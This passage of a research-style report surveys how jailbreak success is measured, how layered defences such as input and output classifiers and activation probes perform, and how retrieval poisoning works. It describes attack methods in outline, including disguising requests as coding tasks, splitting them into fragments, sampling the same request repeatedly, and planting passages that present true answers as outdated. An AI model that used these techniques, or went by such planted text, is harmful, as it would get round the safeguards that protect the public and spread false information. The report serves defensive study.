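Early researchers often counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, a method that takes little compute. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the attack translated requests into languages that are rare in training data and translated the answers back. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by searching for refusal phrases, 62.7% when measured by a trained classifier, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers looked through 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that in 31 of them the model neither refused nor helped, but merely translated the request back into English.

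Researchers had noticed the problem earlier. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly and colleagues argued that the absence of a refusal does not make an answer useful, and found that existing automated judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Their replacement, StrongREJECT, scores an answer by

$$
z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}
$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal always scores 0. An answer that sounds convincing ($c=5$) but contains nothing specific ($s=1$) scores 0.5, which falls just short under the rule that Nguyen and colleagues used, where a success must score above 0.5. With $s=4$ as well, it scores 0.875.

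A convincing answer can still be wrong. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make a model less capable. Researchers call this loss of answer quality the "jailbreak tax". One way to measure it is to put harmless questions with known answers through the jailbreak and compare the model's accuracy with and without it:

$$
\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{A_{\text{normal}}-A_{\text{jailbreak}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}
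$$

If a model normally solves 80% of a set of mathematics problems but only 60% under the jailbreak, the tax is 25%, because its accuracy has fallen by a quarter. The loss on mathematics may differ from the loss on a harmful task. A high tax could ruin instructions for a difficult technical attack, but it matters less for an abusive leaflet, which does not have to be clever.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The first set contained 400 answers, including refusals. JADES breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench's judge, a classifier trained for the purpose.

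The second set contained 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and people had marked 73 as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, another public test suite, agreed with people on 85.5% of the answers, compared with 78% for a judge that called every answer a failure. Of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes, people had marked more than a third as failures.

JADES came first on both sets. Its designers built the first set, which may have favoured it there, but they did not build the second. Both sets are in English, so the ranking may not hold for attacks that rely on other languages. To compare the methods fairly, Mu also ran most of the judges on the same language model, so a judge may perform differently with the model its designers chose.

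False positives do the most damage when a system is hard to jailbreak. If $s$ is the true success rate, $R$ the share of real successes that the judge catches and $F$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

$$
\text{measured rate}=Rs+F(1-s)
$$

In Mu's first set, $F$ was 5.8% for JADES, the lowest of the six. At that rate, if the true success rate is 2% and the judge catches 90% of real successes, the measured success rate is about 7.5%. That is nearly four times the true rate, and most of the reported successes are mistakes. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts, including some that it marked as failures.

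A crude judge can still be useful for comparing models. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, measured jailbreak success rates for 79 models with a refusal-phrase search and a language-model judge. The two sets of rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.86), so models that looked vulnerable by one measure usually looked vulnerable by the other, even if the percentages differed.

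The same researchers offer a way to retest with 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622. They used a new model's answers to those 50 prompts, together with stored answers from models they had already tested, to predict whether it was in the most vulnerable quarter. Their predictions scored 0.94 on a measure of detection quality for which 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25. An operator could use this screening to decide which versions of a system to test fully, but it would not reveal a new attack.

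### What repeated attempts do

Jailbreakers rarely stop after one refusal, and their chance of succeeding at least once grows with each attempt. If each independent attempt has a $p=0.5\%$ chance of success, the earlier formula, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives about a 39% chance of at least one success after $k=100$ attempts and 99% after 1,000. A system with this per-attempt success rate would still stop 508 attempts in a row about 8% of the time, so GOV.UK Chat's record does not rule it out.

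Repeating a harmful request can work even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, and none succeeded when sent once. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the answers varied. The success rate was now 100% when measured by searching for refusal phrases, and 50% according to the judge using StrongREJECT's criteria. One of the researchers read the answers and put the rate at roughly 42%, by a subjective standard.

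Some of the apparent increase comes from the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly counts 5.8% of failed jailbreak attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, it has a 99.7% chance of miscounting at least one of 100 failed attempts. Real judges probably make fewer mistakes on plain refusals, and they tend to repeat the same mistakes. But keeping only the highest-scoring of 100 answers still favors answers that the judge mistakenly scored too high.

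The formula is often wrong for real attacks because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose that 5 of 100 requests each have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other 95 have none. The average chance is 0.5%, as before, but after 100 attempts about 5% of requests will have succeeded, not the 39% given by the formula. Luo and Han's results for plain requests show a similar pattern. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded for 5% of goals within 15 attempts and for 9% within 80. If all goals had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, about 24% would have succeeded within 80. Most of the successes seem to come from a few vulnerable requests, which a tester can find by reporting the results for each request separately.

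Attempts can also affect one another, since attackers learn from refusals and operators may block their accounts. If the software removes all randomness from the model's choice of words, repeating a prompt exactly should produce the same answer each time. The most informative result is therefore a curve of measured success against the number of attempts, which can be drawn without assuming that attempts are independent.

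### Universal jailbreaks and the time needed to find one

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many requests, so once someone has found it, the next harmful request takes almost no effort. An attack success rate of 100% does not prove that an attacker has found one, because each request might have needed its own prompt. To check for one, the tester should apply a successful method unchanged to requests that were not used to develop it.

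A universal jailbreak for one model may fail on another. Xu and colleagues generated prompts against four models and tried them on three others. Even the attack that carried over best succeeded only 43% of the time on average.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This reflects the work a safeguard creates for an attacker better than a success rate does. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) reported that jailbreak times for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

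The improvement does not cover every kind of harm. In one comparison, Davies reported that jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put most effort into preventing catastrophic misuse, so a request for the city's abusive leaflet would probably meet the weaker protection. Davies also found that open models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so choosing a more capable model would not in itself make the city's assistant safer.

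In spring 2026, the institute found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. GPT-5.6 followed in July. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's account of the tests, says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in that model in every round up to launch, some within hours.

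The earlier 5-hour figure concerns biology and the 2026 figures concern cyberattacks, for which OpenAI uses different safeguards, so together they do not show that resistance stopped improving after 2025. The times also depend on the testers' access. For its work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. Penligent describes similarly extensive inside access in the GPT-5.6 tests. An outsider with the same skills would probably need longer, but many outsiders can search at once.

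### What recent comparisons and system cards report

Xu and colleagues tested models released between 2023 and 2025, so their results do not describe today's best systems. Averaged over 13 attacks, the success rate was 16.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 59.2% for GPT-3.5. Success rates varied widely between attacks. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an attack based on optimised strings succeeded only 5% of the time, but one that disguises the request as a harmless task succeeded 79.5% of the time. An attacker will choose the second, so the highest success rate is more useful to an operator than the average.

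Luo and Han also found that disguised requests worked best. Their strongest attack of this kind succeeded on 60% of goals with Claude Sonnet 4, within 36 queries per goal. Plain requests with the same budget succeeded on 6%, so most of the effect came from the disguise rather than the extra attempts.

The two studies cover several of the same attacks and some of the same models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, but their figures often differ. The table compares their results for GPT-3.5.

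| Attack on GPT-3.5 | Xu and colleagues | Luo and Han | Queries per goal in Luo and Han |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as a coding task | 49.5% | 100% | 36 |
| Request with its text rearranged | 62% | 100% | 36 |
| Request in several languages | 68.5% | 95% | 36 |
| Persuasion | 62.5% | 59% | 80 |
| Automatically varied templates | 92.5% | 69% | 80 |

Luo and Han's query budgets may explain why some of their figures are higher, since they count a goal as broken if any query succeeds. The budgets alone don't easily explain the last row, where their figure is much lower. The studies also used different sets of requests, and may have used different versions of the model or the attacks. A reader who compared one figure from each study could conclude that an attack had become stronger or weaker when only the test had changed.

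For the newest models, much of the evidence comes from system cards, which developers publish to describe a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one Nvidia A100 GPU. This indicates how much effort OpenAI put into the search, but the figure alone is not enough to judge how resistant the model became.

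The same card shows that a safety score depends on the conversations tested. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, gave an answer that broke OpenAI's rules about 5% of the time. In a simulation based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the corresponding rate was about 0.07%. Both figures may be right, but neither measures how well the model resists a skilled attacker trying to jailbreak it.

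OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the company's flagship model, describes two jailbreak tests. OpenAI ran both on the model alone, without the filters that protect the public service. One uses a fixed set of prompts, half of them from an automated attacker not used in Astra's training. The other uses attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the $n$ allowed attempts, so the test accounts for repeated attempts.

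OpenAI reports that Astra resisted jailbreaks better than its earlier models in both tests. These results are better evidence than a test on familiar prompts because they include attackers kept out of training. But OpenAI notes that it built the fixed prompts to defeat earlier models, which partly explains why those models scored worse. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI also designed the attacks and scored the answers itself.

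The Astra card's figure for indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions come from outside material, is easy to confuse with these results. The model resisted 99.79% of attempts. This is an average per query, not the chance of resisting every attack in a series. If attempts were independent, a system with that score would have about an 81% chance of resisting all of 100 attempts, and about a 12% chance of resisting all of 1,000.

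OpenAI warns in both cards that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because it changes the test conversations, the judges and its own rules from one card to the next. An older model's score may also change, since OpenAI often retests a later version of the model. To choose between two models, the city should run its own list of harmful and harmless requests on both, with the same system prompt, filters, judge and number of attempts.

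## Defending against jailbreaks and judging the defence

No safeguard stops every jailbreak, so developers use several in a row, and an attack has to get past all of them. This approach is called defence in depth. Each layer also uses computing power, adds delay or refuses some harmless requests, and an operator who measures only the attack success rate will miss these drawbacks.

### The layers in the order a request meets them

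The first defence is to check accounts. A provider can restrict a powerful model to customers it has vetted, or suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests. Luo and Han mention a milder measure, which is to apply stricter filters to accounts that have repeatedly broken the rules. Such checks make repeated attempts harder, but they don't stop a first attempt. Identity is also hard to establish. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

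Next, an input classifier, usually a smaller language model, scores the request and blocks it if the score is too high. This catches plainly harmful requests and familiar jailbreaks before the main model uses computing power on an answer. The classifier does worse when the harm isn't visible in the request. A user can scatter fragments of a harmful request through harmless text. Other requests are harmful or legitimate depending on who sends them, such as a request for a boil-water notice, which is legitimate if it comes from the council's press office.

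If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. This requires no separate system, but safety training has the weaknesses described earlier, such as refusals that depend on the first few words. One remedy is to train the model to reason about a written policy before it answers. OpenAI introduced its version, called deliberative alignment, in 2024. A model receives the policy along with a request and writes out how the policy applies. The developers keep the examples that follow the policy well, delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. A second model that can see the policy then scores further answers, and training rewards the ones that comply. This is meant to help the model apply the rules to what the user is really asking for, even in a format that the training examples never covered. The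 reasoning uses extra tokens.

A probe can check the model's activations for the traces of harm described earlier while the model writes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. But the probe they trained flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

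An output classifier checks the answer, so it can catch harmful text however the user disguised the request. Chatbots usually display a reply as they write it, so the classifier has to judge unfinished text. If it reacts late, the user has already read the harmful part. The classifier can also miss an answer written in code words that only the prompt explains.

The last layer reviews conversations after they happen. It can connect requests that look innocent individually and uncover attacks that every earlier layer missed, though too late to prevent the first harm. The provider must keep records for this review. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company began to require 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model, despite the harm to its relations with customers, so that it could study and stop jailbreaks.

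*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sort these records. After each reply, Anthropic's software adds a short instruction, and the model assesses whether the conversation may involve a harmful request, what kind of harm it is, whether it refused and how urgently a person should look. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. With Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. A jailbreak that misleads the model might also distort its assessment.

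### How written rules become a classifier

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its input and output classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents them as a defence against universal jailbreaks that would help a non-expert make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed categories limit over-refusal by showing the classifier where the boundary lies. A city could write its own list, which might allow questions about how much fluoride is poisonous and block false boil-water notices written as if by the council.

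The researchers then turned the list into training data:

1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests covering each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
2. Software translated and paraphrased the examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them. The meaning stayed the same, so the label did too.
3. A model invented further attacks from descriptions of existing ones, including attacks that use long contexts or several turns.
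4. The researchers added a large pool of harmless text and fine-tuned language models on the whole collection.

To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the list and generate new data, without having to wait for real attacks to collect.

Each example has one label for the whole text, but the output classifier must give a verdict at every token. Let $z_\tau$ be its raw score after token $\tau$, and let $\sigma$ convert a score into a probability. By the later part of training, the researchers use the highest probability so far:

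$$
p_T=\max_{\tau\le T}\sigma(z_\tau)
$$

If three successive tokens give probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.20, then $p_T$ after each token is 0.05, 0.60 and 0.60. This matches how the classifier works in use, because the software stops the answer once the probability passes the threshold, and later harmless words cannot reverse that.

### What the paid attackers found

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues recruited attackers through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. They invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited took an active part. The attackers learned how the system worked and received ten harmful questions. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the system to answer.

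An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards. A language model graded each answer against a checklist. For most of the programme, attackers could see which answers had passed and try again once, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get.

Over an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), they submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five.

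In the best reports, attackers mostly exploited the checklist. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that matched many items by sheer volume. In one report the model did appear to answer everything, but only because a software fault let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed that fault.

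The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which made it unusable as a product. So the researchers built a second version that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. They tested it with automated attacks instead of paid attackers. It blocked 95% of jailbreaks that used techniques kept out of the training data, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%.

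This second version needed 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. The estimate is rough because that increase is only 19 conversations, and refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the attackers' prompts. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, because the attackers tended to soften their questions. Safety training reduced this to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The input classifier's larger effect may partly reflect the order in which the layers were added, since the output classifier came second and could catch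 only what the input classifier had missed.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could break a harmful request into pieces that the input classifier did not recognise, or have the model answer in terms that looked harmless without the prompt. Both methods carry a jailbreak tax. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. These are taxes of about 56% and 34% by the earlier formula. The gap suggests that attackers may find versions that reduce accuracy less.

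The researchers' first remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This made code words easier to detect but increased the compute the classifiers needed by half. They then split the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier can be oversensitive because the exchanges it flags are checked again, not refused.

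In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their raw scores:

$$
z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}
$$

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is −0.25, which is below a threshold of 0, so the exchange would go through. The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes.

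Paid attackers tested each design with eight harmful questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost of the classifiers | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
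| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the original classifiers added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as in the 2025 study, the new ones add less than 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks. If attempts were independent, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The probe probably accounts for little of the fall in the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own comparison the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

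No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours. The paid attackers had also found none for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme later did, with automated tools and considerable effort. Defences that researchers report as strong often fail against adaptive attacks.

### Combining defences

Most operators can't build systems like these, but they can put ready-made filters around a rented model. In September 2026, Luo and Han compared 15 defences, alone and in combination. Some block inputs, some add to or rewrite the prompt, and some block outputs. The researchers measured the average cut in success rate across five attacks, so a 90% cut would lower an attack's success rate from 80% to 8%.

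Each additional output filter helped less than the one before. The best single filter cut attack success by 70.8%, the best pair by 83.7%, the best three by 86.7% and all four by 87.6%. Changing the prompt was much less effective. The best pair of changes cut attack success by 30.5% and lowered answer quality by 13.9%. Applying the same two changes in the opposite order cut attack success by only 21.9%, and no tested combination of three beat the best pair.

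Combinations across stages did better. Luo and Han recommend three, depending on whether the operator cares most about cost, answer quality or security.

| Combination | Cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small input filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | None | 1.2% |
| Two input and two output filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds | 7.2–8.0% |
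| Two input filters, one prompt change and three output filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds | 7.6–8.0% |

The last column comes from testing two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Without the filters, neither model refused any of them. The filters cut attack success on these models by similar amounts, from 84.8% to 100%.

In the second combination, the input pair alone cut attack success by 82.3% and the output pair alone by 83.7%. If the two pairs missed attacks independently, about 17.7% × 16.3%, or 2.9%, of the original attack success would remain, but the actual figure was 5.4%. The calculation is approximate because these are averages over different attacks, but it suggests that the filters miss some of the same attacks. A layer that works differently, such as an account limit, may therefore add more protection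 than another filter.

Each attack used a single prompt, and Luo and Han chose the attacks because they had succeeded against undefended models. An attacker who adapts to the filters or escalates over several turns would probably do better.

How well a defence works also depends on the model. Helm and colleagues point out that researchers design and validate most defences on a single model. In their tests of defences that add text to the prompt, a defence developed on one model worked better on models that behaved similarly than on models from the same company. The city should therefore retest its defences whenever it changes models, even if it stays with the same provider.

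### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service handles 10 million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 950 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged messages are harmful.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of messages that are harmful, $R$ the share of these that the classifier catches and $F$ the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, then

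$$
\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{R\pi}{R\pi+F(1-\pi)}
$$

When harm is rare, $F$ affects the result far more than $R$ does. Catching every harmful message would barely change the result, leaving it at about 9%, but cutting the false flags to 0.01% would raise it to 49%.

The same classifier would look excellent where attacks are more common. In the GOV.UK Chat pilots, 508 of about 26,000 questions, or roughly 2%, were jailbreak attempts. With that share of attacks, about 95% of the classifier's flags would be correct. An operator should therefore not assume that a vendor's figure from a test set full of attacks will hold for its own traffic.

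The operator's response to a flag also matters. Blocking 9,999 harmless messages out of 10 million may be tolerable, because the affected users can rephrase their requests. If the operator suspended an account after a single flag, it could punish more than ten innocent users for every guilty one.

A second check greatly reduces false flags. Suppose it confirms 95% of the harmful messages that the first classifier flagged and only 1% of the harmless ones. About 902 harmful and 100 harmless messages remain, so 90% of the final flags are correct. This assumes that the harmless messages flagged by the first classifier are no more likely than other harmless messages to be flagged by the second, which is optimistic if both classifiers were trained on the same data.

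At the 1% false-positive rate that Zhang and colleagues report, 10 million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false flags for human reviewers. No small team could read them all, so the review depends on how well the system ranks flagged conversations by urgency.

### One model under different safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The public got Fable 5. When it receives certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, it passes them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

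When a request is passed on instead of refused, a user with a harmless question still gets an answer. This let Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With the margin in place, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material.

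Users noticed that harmless questions could trigger the classifiers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to bring in the weaker model the day after launch. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Anthropic's early data showed that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. That leaves up to 5% that didn't, as much as 100 times the 0.05% refusal rate in the classifier study. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts sessions and the other individual queries, and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects. But the 0.05% is clearly a poor guide to what users of Fable 5 experienced at launch.

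On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models, which led to the suspension. It did so because researchers at Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5 and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

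Anthropic later found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Later, in August, the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin,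 2026).

The dispute showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could do with other tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first. So would a jailbreak that gets the city's assistant to write an abusive leaflet, even if it worked every time. An attack success rate reflects only part of this, so a tester should report both how often an attack worked and what it made possible when it did.

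### Why open-weight models have fewer defences

Anthropic could change Fable 5's safeguards after release because the company or its partners control the servers the model runs on. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up that control. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without account checks, input and output classifiers or a record of conversations, and nobody can force them to install a new classifier when researchers discover a jailbreak.

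That leaves only what the developer built into the parameters, and a user can undo safety training by the methods described earlier. Training the model to reason about a policy does not solve this, because a user can fine-tune that behaviour away too. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, but this works only for harms that depend on specialist knowledge, and would not stop a model from writing an abusive leaflet.

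An open model can still be a reasonable choice for the city. If the city runs the model on its own servers, it can add every layer itself, including a probe, because it has access to the activations. Those layers would protect the people who use the city's assistant but would not affect someone who runs another copy at home.

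## How false passages take over a grounded answer

Safeguards against jailbreaks do little against knowledge poisoning, because the resident's question is harmless. The attack is entirely in the planted passage, which has to be retrieved and then used when the model writes the grounded answer.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for a successful attack. The planted passage must rank among the top $k$ for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's chosen answer after reading it (the generation condition).

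In the earlier example, a consultation letter falsely claims that the city's water exceeds the legal limit for fluoride. For the attack to work, the letter must closely match the resident's question and also state the false answer. The assistant passes five passages to the model, and the fifth-best genuine passage has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, so the letter must score above 0.80 to be included. A letter about roadworks with one false sentence on fluoride might score 0.40, so it would not reach the model. A letter that only asks whether the water contains too much fluoride might score 0.95, but it contains no claim for the model to repeat.

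The chance of success depends on how many planted passages reach the model. If $P(m)$ is the probability that exactly $m$ of them do, and $a_m$ is the share of cases in which the model then gives the false answer, the expected attack success rate is

$$
\mathrm{ASR}=\sum_{m=1}^{k}P(m)\,a_m
$$

If an attacker's single passage has an 80% chance of being retrieved and, once retrieved, a 50% chance of changing the model's answer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time.

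### The PoisonedRAG experiments

Zou and colleagues used three public sets of questions, each with its own store of passages. Natural Questions has about 2.7 million passages and HotpotQA has 5.2 million, both from Wikipedia, while MS-MARCO has 8.8 million from web pages. The researchers picked 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and had GPT-4 choose a wrong answer to each question as the target.

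The attacker in the test could add passages to the store but could not read it, and could not query or inspect the model that wrote the answers. In the harder version, the attacker also knew nothing about the retriever. For each question, the researchers planted five short passages, which GPT-4 usually wrote in one to three tries. The system then retrieved five passages per question.

When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across eight models, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%. Giving the attacker the retriever's parameters made little difference. An attack counted as successful whenever the false answer appeared in the reply, which slightly overstated the success rate. When people checked GPT-4's replies to Natural Questions, the rate fell from 97% to 92%.

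The attack depended on the planted texts both resembling the question and stating the false claim. On the Natural Questions dataset, texts that only resembled the question took nearly every place in the top five retrieved passages but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Texts that only stated the false claim took about half of those places and produced the false answer 69% of the time.

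These results come from conditions that unusually favoured the attacker, who planted as many passages as the system retrieved. On Natural Questions, planted passages filled 96% of the retrieved places, so the model received almost no other text. The researchers also directly set how many of the five retrieved passages were planted, which gives values for $a_m$.

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
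|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One false passage among four others still determined the answer about half the time. A system that decided by majority would have rejected it.

Zou and colleagues tried four defences. Rewording the question before the search only lowered the attack's success rate to between 79% and 93%. Removing duplicate passages changed nothing, because GPT-4 had worded each planted passage differently. A filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, could not catch the planted passages without also flagging many genuine ones. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five worked better, because about 90% of the text the model read was then genuine. But the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions, and the model had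 to process ten times as many passages.

The attack was also hard to notice from outside. Planted passages turned up for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, and they changed none of the answers. The city could run a long accuracy test on its assistant and see no decline unless the test included the question about the legal limit.

### One passage instead of five

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues object that planting five passages per question is resource-intensive and makes detection more likely. They tested an unpoisoned system on 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. Five planted passages therefore seem excessive, since a single one usually competes with only one or two passages that contradict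 it, and the rest are irrelevant.

The CorruptRAG attack plants one passage per question. It tries to discredit the genuine passages, rather than outnumber them, by presenting the true answer as out of date. This approach is designed to exploit language models' tendency to favor recent information.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) develops the same idea into a short story. The false passage presents the true answer as once accepted, describes invented events that overturned it and attributes the new answer to several authorities. In the city's case, this might be a letter describing a fictitious recalibration of the waterworks' instruments and naming institutes that supposedly confirmed the new readings.

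The researchers compared five attacks, each limited to one passage per question, on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range of success rates across the models. AuthChain, a 2025 attack, supports the false answer with a chain of invented evidence and an appeal to authority.

| Attack, one passage per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
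| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a language model | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |
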